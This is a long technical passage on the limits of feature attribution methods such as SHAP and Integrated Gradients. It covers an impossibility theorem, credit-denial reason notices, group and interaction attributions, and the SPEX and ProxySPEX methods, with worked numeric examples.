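Users also pick the k features with the highest scores as the k whose joint removal lowers the output most. In the running example, features 2 and 3 have the highest scores, but removing them lowers the output less than removing any other pair. The mistake can be much larger when features are redundant. Suppose a model has 19 features, ten of which are interchangeable, and the output rises by 10 if at least one of those ten is present. The other nine add 0.9 each. The interchangeable features get scores of 1 and the others get 0.9, for a correct total of 18.1. Removing the nine features with the highest scores leaves one interchangeable feature, so the output does not change, while removing the nine with the lowest scores lowers it by 8.1.

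The nine highest-scoring features are all among the ten interchangeable ones. Removing those nine leaves the tenth in place, so the output doesn't change. Removing the nine lowest-scoring features lowers the output by 8.1.

Adding two scores to get the features' joint effect is no safer. In the running example, the scores of features 1 and 2 sum to 3, but removing both lowers the output by 5. The sum can even have the wrong sign:

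f = 3·x1·x3 + 3·x2·x3 − 2·x1 − 2·x2

At (1, 1, 1) the output is 2 and the scores are (−0.5, −0.5, 3). Removing features 1 and 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0, although their scores sum to −1, which suggests that the output would rise by 1. Adding the same two features to the baseline changes the output by −4. The two features therefore contribute 2 in the first case and −4 in the second, and the sum of −1 is the average of these effects and a poor estimate of either.

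### A theorem about small changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim (PNAS, January 2024), shows that for one kind of question these failures do not come only from careless reading, because no better rule could extract the right conclusions from the same scores. The paper treats the reading of scores as a hypothesis test. A user sees the scores for one input and has to decide between two claims about the model near that input, for example that the output rises when feature j rises slightly, or that it falls.

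A test is any rule, possibly with some randomness, that turns the scores into a decision. It has two success rates, one for models whose output rises and one for models whose output falls, each measured on the model in that group where the test does worst. (Statisticians call these rates sensitivity and specificity, which is another meaning of "sensitivity".) Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rises" 70% of the time has success rates of 70% and 30%. Under the theorem, no test that uses scores from a complete and linear attribution method can have success rates that sum to more than 100%, so in the worst case reading the scores is no better than guessing.

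The theorem allows the baseline to be a distribution of inputs instead of a single input. Completeness then uses the average output over that distribution, as SHAP does. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the axiom discussed earlier. It applies to models that are a sum of single-feature functions, and it requires each feature's score to equal the score the method would give if that feature's function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear in this sense.

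Two assumptions are also needed. Roughly, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not constrain its behaviour farther away, which is easily true of neural networks. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the two claims are about.

The proof constructs models with opposite behaviour near the input and identical scores. A version with one feature is enough to show the idea. Take two models that pass through the following points, with straight lines in between:

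| Feature value | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the rising model | 0 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Output of the falling model | 0 | 2.1 | 2 | 1.9 |

At an input of 1 with a baseline of 0, both models output 2, and every complete method gives the feature a score of 2. A test receives the same score in both cases, so it returns "rises" with the same probability p. It is then right with probability p on the rising model and 1 − p on the falling one, and these probabilities sum to 1. We can make both models as large as we like by adding the same functions of other features to each, and their scores will still match.

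Changing both models' output at the baseline can give the score any value, so no score rules out either behaviour. This argument requires at least part of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood. If all of it lay inside, a model's behaviour near the input would restrict the score.

An appendix to the paper uses the same idea to extend the theorem to groups of features. Two functions of a group can agree at the input and at the baseline but move in opposite directions when all the group's features increase slightly. The group's total score is the same for both functions, so adding up the scores does not show which way the output would move.

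The theorem concerns small changes near the input, whereas a removal effect comes from resetting features to the baseline. The scores in the table match the removal effect exactly, because removing the feature lowers the output by 2 in both models. Both models are also additive, and remain so when other features are included in the same way, so their subset errors are zero. Infidelity measured by removing features would be zero too. So even a perfect result on removal tests doesn't show whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output.

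Scores can have the correct signs and still mispredict the effect of removing a subset of features. In the running example, all three scores are positive and the output rises with each feature, but the predictions are wrong for four of the seven subsets.

### How often the scores mislead

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on trained networks. The two tasks were recourse, which means finding how to change a feature to get a better output, and identifying spurious features, which the model should not depend on. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on both. Methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the input, such as the gradient, did better on simple tabular data but not on images.

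These experiments matter because the theorem proves only that there are models on which every test fails, and such models might never arise in practice. Ordinary training evidently produces networks on which complete methods give little help with these tasks. But methods without completeness also failed on images, so completeness is not the only problem.

How often a score has the wrong sign also depends on the baseline. Let f = a·x² + b·x at x = 1, where a and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The slope at the input is 2a + b. With a single baseline of 0, the score is a + b, which has the opposite sign from the slope in about 10% of models. With a baseline distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is a, so the score is b, which has the opposite sign from the slope in about 35% of models. An error rate found with one baseline may therefore not hold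 for another, even when both have the same mean.

### When the models are simpler

The theorem is a worst-case result over a rich class of models. A user who knows that the model belongs to a smaller class may be able to draw reliable conclusions from the same scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that a large positive score does not establish that a feature is important if the assumptions about the model are too general.

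For Integrated Gradients, a limit on the model's curvature is enough. Let M be the greatest curvature along the line from the baseline b to the input x, measured by how fast the gradient can change per unit of distance. The gradient at any point on the line then differs from the gradient at the input by at most M times the distance between them. Averaging along the line gives

|aᵢ/(xᵢ − bᵢ) − slope at the input| ≤ M · (distance from b to x)/2

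If the ratio aᵢ/(xᵢ − bᵢ) is larger in size than the right-hand side, it has the same sign as the slope at the input. In a milder version of the running example, x1 + 0.4·x2·x3, M is 0.4 and the distance is √3, so the right-hand side is 0.35. The scores are (1, 0.2, 0.2), so only feature 1's score is large enough to guarantee its sign. In the running example itself, M is 4 and the right-hand side is 3.5, which is larger than any of the scores, so no sign is guaranteed, although all of them are correct. A ReLU network generally has no finite M, because its slope jumps.

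Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more broadly whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with all the models in a known class that give the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set has lower Rademacher complexity than the original one. Rademacher complexity is roughly how well the models in a set can fit random labels.

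By this standard, SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but informative about those whose slopes and curvature are known to be low. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties with the explanation, or state that the explanation holds throughout a region instead of at a single point.

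Their further claim that, without such assurances, nobody can deduce any tangible information from an explanation is too strong. A reader who knows the output and a complete attribution can subtract the total from the output to get the baseline output. That is a definite fact about the model, although it does little to narrow down the rest of the model. Similarly, the gradient gives the direction in which a small enough change moves the output, even for a class of functions about which it is not informative in their sense.

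Lacking completeness or linearity doesn't make a method reliable either. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method for attributing a language model's output to its internal parts and proves that it has neither property. The method only compares scores with one another, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't affect its calculations. The total is therefore arbitrary, and under ordinary gradient descent it stays at zero. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to such a method, but a user would still need separate evidence before using its scores to draw conclusions about small changes.

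Stating the question precisely also helps. For example, someone who wants to know whether raising a feature by 0.1 would raise the output can run the model on the changed input.

### Completeness and the slope

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) report the related result that, in general, no attribution can be both complete and weakly dependent on the input. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region its output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. An attribution is weakly dependent on the input if its scores stay the same throughout each region, as the gradient does.

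Suppose the output in some region is w·x + c, where w is the list of weights, not all zero, and c is a constant. The delta then varies from one input to another. If the scores are the same everywhere in the region, their sum is too, so it can't match the delta at every input. Such scores therefore don't satisfy completeness as defined here.

Expressing the scores per unit of input avoids the conflict only in special cases. Each score is then multiplied by xᵢ − bᵢ before adding, and the total can be right throughout the region only if the scores equal the weights and

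w·b + c = f(b)

The region's formula must also match the model's output at the baseline. This holds for linear models, for inputs in the same region as the baseline, and for ReLU networks without additive constants when the baseline is zero. Srinivas and Fleuret list the same exceptions.

Their own proof uses a looser definition of completeness, which only requires that the output can be calculated from the scores and the input. With D features, a region has D weights and one constant, but an attribution has only D scores, so they conclude that two different models must share the same scores. Comparing these counts doesn't prove this, because a single real number can encode two others by alternating their digits. The proof works if the scores must also change continuously with the weights and the constant, which rules out such encodings.

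To illustrate the conflict, they use a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives:

| Input | Scores | Slopes at the input |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) | (3, 1) |
| (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (3, 1) |
| (4, 4) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) |

Srinivas and Fleuret find these scores counter-intuitive, because the output is more sensitive to x1 at all three inputs, yet x1 gets the higher score only at the last. Whether the scores are wrong depends on the question. The following continuous function has the same scores and slopes at these inputs:

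f = x1 + 2·max(0, x1 − 1) + 3·x2 − 2·max(0, x2 − 1)

The model is additive, so each score equals the effect of removing that feature. At (1.5, 1.5), removing x2 lowers the output by 3.5 and removing x1 lowers it by 2.5, even though x1 has the steeper slope. As with the two investments at the start, both measures are correct. The slope measures the effect of a small change in a feature, while the score measures the effect of removing it.

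Srinivas and Fleuret resolve the conflict by also giving scores to the constants inside the network. For a ReLU network, multiplying each feature and each constant by its gradient and adding the results gives exactly the output. The scores then have the correct total, but they don't predict how the output changes when a feature is removed. For example, the network 1 − max(0, 1 − x) outputs 1 at x = 2. The feature x gets a score of 0 and the constant outside the ReLU gets 1, but resetting x to zero lowers the output to 0.

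### Reasons for refusing credit

The choice between these questions matters when a lender uses scores to explain why it rejected an application. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference applicant, uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares as the reasons for the rejection.

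In one example, a model predicts the log-odds of default, so a higher output is worse for the applicant. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) together add 4 to the output, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley score | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
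| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley scores sum to 9.5, the full difference from the reference applicant. A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. It would omit the two factors that would each lower the log-odds by 4 if corrected alone. If the lender had recorded the applicant's utilisation incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

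Ranking the factors by single corrections also fails to select the best pair. It selects credit history and utilisation, but correcting either one already removes the whole penalty, so correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4, the smallest reduction of any pair. Correcting late payments and inquiries lowers the log-odds by 5.5, and correcting utilisation and late payments lowers them by 7.

Shanklin and colleagues also describe a case that favours Shapley values. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so a ranking by single corrections scores both at zero. If the penalty is 4 and two other factors add 1 and 0.5, the Shapley scores are 2, 2, 1 and 0.5. A notice based on these scores lists the two factors behind the penalty, and correcting both lowers the log-odds by 4. A notice based on single corrections lists the other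 two, and correcting those lowers the log-odds by only 1.5.

American law does not settle which ranking to use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects an application or makes certain unfavourable changes to existing credit must state the "principal reasons". According to the official interpretation, as Shanklin and colleagues quote it, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit-scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and must include every principal reason. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

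The interpretation does not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but it gives two examples. A lender may name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, taken either over all applicants or over those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that the duty applies equally when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation still apply, and a 2026 change to Regulation B left the notice requirement in place.

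Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice should guide the choice. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis for their decisions, and to let applicants learn where they fell short and correct errors. The Shapley ranking makes sense if a principal reason is a factor responsible for a large share of the difference in scores. It is harder to defend if the notice is meant to show applicants which corrections would help them most. Completeness doesn't help decide between these purposes, particularly since the notice lists reasons without their scores and the applicant never sees the total.

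The purpose of the notice also affects the choice of baseline. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration uses a reference applicant at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues prefer one close to the approval threshold, because the applicant needs to know why she failed to qualify, not why she differs from someone who qualified easily. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) similarly calculates Shapley values using counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would receive a different decision, and sets out the assumptions needed to read the scores as a guide to what to change. But a closer baseline doesn't remove interactions. If the reference applicant has both a longer credit history and lower utilisation, the Shapley value still divides their joint effect between the two features, and correcting either one removes all of that effect.

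## What to use when the question is about a subset

A question about a subset of features is usually a question about the model's output on some other input. The simplest way to answer it is to run the model on that input. Scores and other summaries become useful when there are too many inputs to run the model on each one.

| Question | What to do | Extra runs of the model | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
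| What happens without these features? | Set them to the baseline | 1 | Covers only that subset and baseline |
| What does a small change do here? | Make the change | 1 per change | Misses what happens between tested values |
| What happens if some n features go missing? | Sample subsets of size n | 100 or more | Misses rare bad combinations |
| How much credit does each group get? | Merge each group, then attribute | Up to 2^G for G groups | Depends on the grouping, and may not match the removal effect |
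| What would any subset do? | Fit interaction terms | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Leaves out large or weak interactions |
| How should we divide one known total? | Use a complete attribution | Depends on the method | Does not forecast the effects of subsets |

### One subset or one small change

In the running example, running the model once at (0, 0, 1) shows that removing features 1 and 2 lowers the output by 5, not by the 3 predicted from the scores. One run is enough because the analyst already has the output on the full input. If features are removed by averaging over 50 background rows instead of using a single baseline, the analyst needs 50 runs. A different subset, such as features 1 and 3, requires running the model again.

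*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* describes a study in which researchers calculated Shapley values for the eligibility criteria of clinical trials and concluded that criteria with values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. But opposite effects can cancel out to give a value near zero, as with the hall light. Dropping all of these criteria together and recalculating the hazard ratio would test the conclusion directly.

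For small changes near the input, the paper also recommends defining the task and then running the model repeatedly. In the earlier drug example, one run at a dose of 2.1 gives a benefit of 1.89, down from 2 at a dose of 2. To cover a range, the analyst can test doses spaced h apart. If the output never changes by more than L per unit of dose, it can rise above the higher of two neighbouring results, or fall below the lower one, by at most L·h/2 between those doses. Without such a limit, the analyst could miss a narrow spike between them.

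Features that will change together need to be tested together, because their separate effects may not add up to their joint effect. Testing one planned change takes few model runs, but a full search can take many. Trying every combination of five values per feature takes 25 runs for two features and nearly 10 million for ten.

### Many subsets

A clinic that wants to know what happens when any 3 of 20 measurements are missing has 1,140 subsets to test. A small model can run them all in seconds. If 10 are missing, there are 184,756 subsets, so with a slow model the analyst has to test a sample of them.

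The analyst should report the spread of removal effects as well as the average, because the effects can vary widely. The spread could be given as the 5th and 95th percentiles and the largest fall found. In the earlier model with 19 features, ten interchangeable features jointly add 10 and the other nine add 0.9 each. Removing nine features chosen at random lowers the output by 3.8 on average, and 93% of such sets lower it by between 2.7 and 5.4, but the full range is 0 to 8.1.

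A random sample of subsets shows what usually happens but is bad at finding the worst case. A sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 5% of subsets, but the very worst may be much rarer than that. Suppose three of the clinic's 20 measurements can substitute for one another, so that the prediction fails only if all three are missing. A random set of five missing measurements includes all three less than 1% of the time, and 100 such sets have about a 41% chance of missing the problem. A random set of 15 includes all three 40% of the time, so testing larger subsets would reveal the problem almost immediately.

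The sample should also resemble the failures the user expects. If four sensors share a cable, they will fail together, but uniform random sampling will rarely select that combination, so the analyst should test it explicitly.

### Features that belong together

Users often care about groups of features, such as all the pixels in an object or all the columns that describe a person's debts. One option is to treat each group as a single unit that is either present or absent, and compute an attribution for each unit. A group's attribution computed this way generally differs from the sum of its members' individual scores.

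In the three-key safe, the same two keys can have three different values, each correct by its own definition. Each key has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the two keys total 2/3. If we merge them into one unit, the safe needs two units, and each gets 1/2. Removing both keys lowers the output by 1.

| Model and pair | Members' scores added | Merged unit's score | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-key safe, any two keys | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
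| Door that any key opens, any two keys | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Running example, features 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Running example, features 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The Shapley value splits each interaction term equally among its features, so merging a group into one feature changes the group's total only if some term includes at least two features inside the group and at least one outside it. The merged score equals the effect of removing the group when no term includes features both inside and outside it, as for features 2 and 3. When some term does, merging can make the score a worse forecast of the removal effect, as it does for the safe.

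The main advantage of merging features is that it leaves fewer units. If twenty features are merged into five groups, the groups have only 32 combinations, so the analyst can run the model on all of them and read the effect of removing each group from the results, without an attribution.

Merging features into a group can also change the scores of features outside the group. Suppose a model outputs 1 if it has both an applicant's income and her location, and 0 otherwise. Income gets a score of 1/2 if location is one feature, but 1/3 if latitude and longitude are separate features. Anyone who reports scores for groups should therefore say how they formed the groups, and preferably form them before seeing the scores.

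Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, study how attributions depend on the way features are grouped. They argue that conflicts between a group's score and the sum of its members' scores are unavoidable. They define a new group score that uses only the interactions containing every member of the group. A group of s features gets s/k of each such interaction among k features. The members' Shapley values sum to the group's score plus a remainder, which comes from interactions that include some members but not all.

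This score measures how much the features act as a unit, not the effect of removing them. For x1 + x2 at (1, 1), the pair's score is 0 because the features don't interact, although removing both lowers the output by 2. For two keys of the safe, the score is 2/3, which equals the sum of the keys' individual scores. There is therefore no conflict by this definition, even though merging the keys gives 1/2.

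The score also depends on how the analyst describes the interactions. Zheng and colleagues allow AND interactions, which need all their features, and OR interactions, which need any one of them. The three-key door is a single OR interaction worth 1, which gives a pair of keys a score of 2/3. Describing the same door with only AND interactions takes seven terms and gives the pair a score of −1/3. Zheng and colleagues choose the description with the smallest total interaction strength, here the single OR interaction.

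One way to judge whether a group is a natural unit is to calculate how much of the interaction strength involving its members comes from interactions that contain the whole group. In networks trained on functions with known interactions, this share averaged 0.95 for groups that the interactions never split and 0.01 for groups that no interaction fully contained. In BERT-large, a language model, it was 0.74 for the phrase "mesmerizing performances" and 0.43 for "rivaling blair", which includes only part of the film title "Blair Witch". The tests on known functions are convincing, but the two phrases are only illustrations.

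A high share doesn't guarantee that the scores accurately predict the effect of removing a group. The share is 1 for any two keys of the safe, yet neither the merged score nor the sum of the members' scores equals the effect of removing both keys. The scores can predict that effect only if the group interacts little with the features outside it, which the group version of the Shapley residual described earlier can test.

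### Interaction terms and indices

When interactions are strong, reporting them is often better than dividing them among single features. The running example has two terms, 1 for {1} and 4 for {2, 3}. The reader can calculate all seven removal effects exactly by adding up, for each removed subset, every term that shares a feature with it.

The rule is easy to misapply by summing only the terms that lie entirely inside the subset. That sum gives the effect of adding the subset to the baseline. For feature 2 this is 0, while the effect of removing it is 4.

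A full list of terms is rarely practical. Twenty features have 210 terms up to pairs, 1,350 up to triples, and 1,048,575 up to the full set. An interaction index keeps only the sets up to some maximum size, called its order, and redistributes the terms for larger sets among them. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap do this while preserving completeness, meaning that the scores of all the sets they keep sum to the delta.

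Shapley-Taylor leaves every term below the maximum size unchanged. It divides each term above that size equally among the subsets of its features that have exactly the maximum size. At order 2, the safe's single term of 1 involves three keys, so it is divided among three pairs. Each pair gets 1/3 and each single key gets 0.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the constrained regression behind Kernel SHAP by adding a coefficient for each pair of features, or for larger sets at higher orders. In the safe example, at order 2, it gives each pair of keys 1/2 and each single key −1/6, and these values also sum to 1.

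| Keys removed | Fall in output | Shapley value | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | Faith-Shap, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 7/6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last three columns are predictions from each method's scores. Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor both do better than the Shapley value. Faith-Shap has the smaller total squared error of the two, as its definition requires in this case, but Shapley-Taylor is exact when two keys are missing.

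Shapley-Taylor's scores are easier to interpret than Faith-Shap's. Shapley-Taylor's score of 0 for a single key means that the key adds nothing to the baseline by itself. Faith-Shap's −1/6 is a correction that improves the overall fit, not a sign that a key ever lowers the output. It also changes with the order. Each key's score is 1/3 at order 1, −1/6 at order 2 and 0 at order 3. Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor gives too much to the largest sets it keeps and too little to the smaller ones. The objection is fair for someone who wants forecasts, but less so for someone who wants to know what each feature does alone.

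Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap cannot represent interactions above their chosen order, so those interactions still cause errors on subsets. For example, if a model outputs 1 when all ten keys to a safe are present and 0 otherwise, removing one key from the full set lowers the output by 1. The Shapley value predicts a fall of 0.1, Shapley-Taylor at order 2 predicts 0.2, and Faith-Shap at order 2 predicts 0.35. Including pairwise interactions reduces the error, but most of it remains.

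An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, does not satisfy completeness. Its single-feature scores are the ordinary Shapley values, which already sum to the delta, so adding the pair scores counts part of the output again. For the three-key safe, the single scores sum to 1 and the pair scores sum to another 1.5.

### Finding a few interactions among many features

Some recent methods assume that only a few interactions matter and search for those, rather than listing every possible one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this for language model inputs with up to about 1,000 features, such as the words of a review. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-feature methods give positive scores to "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the two words as an interaction.

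SPEX uses a Fourier transform, which describes the output with terms that change sign instead of switching on and off. In the running example, let s be 1 for an absent feature and −1 for a present one. The output is then

f = 1.5 − 0.5·s₁ − s₂ − s₃ + s₂·s₃

The Fourier representation takes five numbers instead of two, but it is less sensitive to noise. An ordinary interaction term for five features adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so independent errors in those outputs make its standard error about 5.7 times that of a single output. A Fourier coefficient reduces the noise by averaging over the outputs. The Fourier coefficients that SPEX finds are straightforward to convert to interaction terms.

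The search works in four steps:

1. Run the model on batches of inputs with chosen features masked. The pattern of masks makes each batch combine the Fourier coefficients into a small number of sums.
2. Because few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient.
3. Repeat each batch with certain masks switched. This flips the signs of the coefficients in a pattern that identifies the features involved, in the same way that an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal.
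4. Subtract the coefficients already found from the other sums and search again.

With the paper's settings, the number of runs for n features is about 3 · 2⁸ · 5 · log₂(n), which is about 25,500 for 100 features and 38,000 for 1,000. The number grows slowly with n but is large for explaining a single output.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX's fitted function on 10,000 random masks per input. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than single-feature methods across film reviews and two question-answering datasets. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when a model doesn't have a small set of dominant interactions.

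Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, achieved the same accuracy with about a tenth as many runs. They noticed that large interactions usually come with smaller ones. If three words interact, pairs of those words tend to matter too. Decision trees learn such patterns well because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX therefore fits an ensemble of small trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and calculates the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to retain the accuracy of the fit on the two datasets they examined.

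On 1,000 test masks per input, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate than LASSO, a regression with one coefficient per feature. For an input with n features, the experiments used between 2·n·log₂(n) and 8·n·log₂(n) model runs to fit each explanation. That is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 features and up to about 37,000 for a 512-word review.

The method is weaker when a large interaction occurs without smaller ones. The hall light with two switches is the simplest case. Its Fourier description has a constant and a pair coefficient but no single-switch coefficients. Splitting on either switch alone does not improve a tree's predictions, so a tree built one switch at a time has no basis for choosing a first split. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse on functions of this kind.

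SHAP scores also had a reported R² below zero on these language tasks. A complete attribution can therefore predict worse than a constant, and the three-key safe shows why. The output is 0 for seven of the eight subsets of keys and 1 for the full set, but the scores of 1/3 predict 1/3 or 2/3 for six of those seven, so the R² is −0.90. Fitting one slope per key and a constant raises it to 0.43, because the regression doesn't have to match the output for the full and empty sets.

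The tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX share a weakness with the linear datamodeling score, because their random masks mostly remove about half the text. In a 256-word text, 95% of the masks remove between about 112 and 144 words. An analyst who wants to delete single sentences should test the fitted function on single-sentence deletions.

The fitted function also helps find the most influential subset. Butler and colleagues use it to find the r features whose joint removal it predicts will change the output most, since trying every set would be impossible. Running the real model once with those features removed then gives their actual effect. The sets found this way changed the output over 20% more than those chosen by single-feature methods.

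Modelling interactions is not always worth the extra computation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for arithmetic problems. A method that considered only single heads did about as well with 300 runs as ProxySPEX did with 500. However, the original ProxySPEX experiments used 5,000 runs for similar searches, and in this comparison ProxySPEX searched only three layers while the other method searched the whole model. The result suggests that single effects may be enough to find a few important parts, but it doesn't show that they predict the effect of removing arbitrary combinations.

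Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) introduced ProxySHAP in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. It also fits trees, but can calculate many kinds of interaction index from them exactly and much faster. It can then estimate the part of the output that the trees miss and correct the scores, but the correction adds noise, which grows quickly with the number of features in an interaction. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of sampled subsets is far above n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the most features in any interaction. For triples among 100 features, that means far more than 10,000 runs.

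Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method. For most datasets, the error was the distance from the true value of the interaction index, which differs from the error in predicting the effect of a removal. The experiment on CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, is closer to a removal test. In it, Thies and colleagues used 1,000 to 100,000 runs per image and measured how the output changed as they inserted or deleted features in the order given by the explanation. ProxySHAP did best without the correction, which took about ten times as long and did not help.

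All these methods depend on the assumption that few interactions matter. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) supports this with its finding that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce language models' outputs on masked inputs with very small errors. But the interactions were themselves calculated from outputs on masked inputs, so this shows that a short list can summarise known outputs. It is weaker evidence that a method can find that list from a small sample.

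### When a complete attribution is the right choice

A complete attribution is the right tool when the task is to divide one known total into shares that add up to it. For example, the firm whose spending rose by 86 has no place in its accounts for an interaction between the price and the exchange rate, so it has to divide that part of the rise between them. Integrated Gradients gives the exchange rate a share of about 15.1.

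A manager might instead ask how much the firm would have saved if the exchange rate had stayed at 1. Spending would have been 5 · 12 · 1 = 60 instead of 90, a saving of 30. The firm can use both 15.1 and 30 as long as nobody presents one as the other, because they are answers to different questions.

The firm should settle its rule for dividing the interactions before anyone knows which department will benefit.

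### What to report with the scores

Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution is meaningful only together with the choices behind it. They list five: how the method represents missing features, the reference input, the path from reference to input, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing scores through a network. Not every method uses all five. These choices tell the reader what the scores mean, and a reader who may add up scores also needs to know how large the errors are. For the attribution (1, 2, 2), a sufficient report would be:

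| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Output explained | f itself, which is 5 at the input (1, 1, 1) |
| Baseline | (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0 |
| Gap in the total | 0: the scores sum to 5 and the delta is 5 |
| Subset error, n = 1 | Typical size 1.6, range −2 to 0 |
| Subset error, n = 2 | Typical size 1.6, range −2 to 0 |
| Subsets tested | All three of each size, with removed features set to the baseline |

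The typical size is the root mean square error. For comparison, the report can add the error of an attribution that predicts no change, which is 3.3 at n = 1 and 4.7 at n = 2. For a larger model, the last row should give the number of subsets drawn at each size and how the analyst drew them. It should also list separately any subsets chosen by name.
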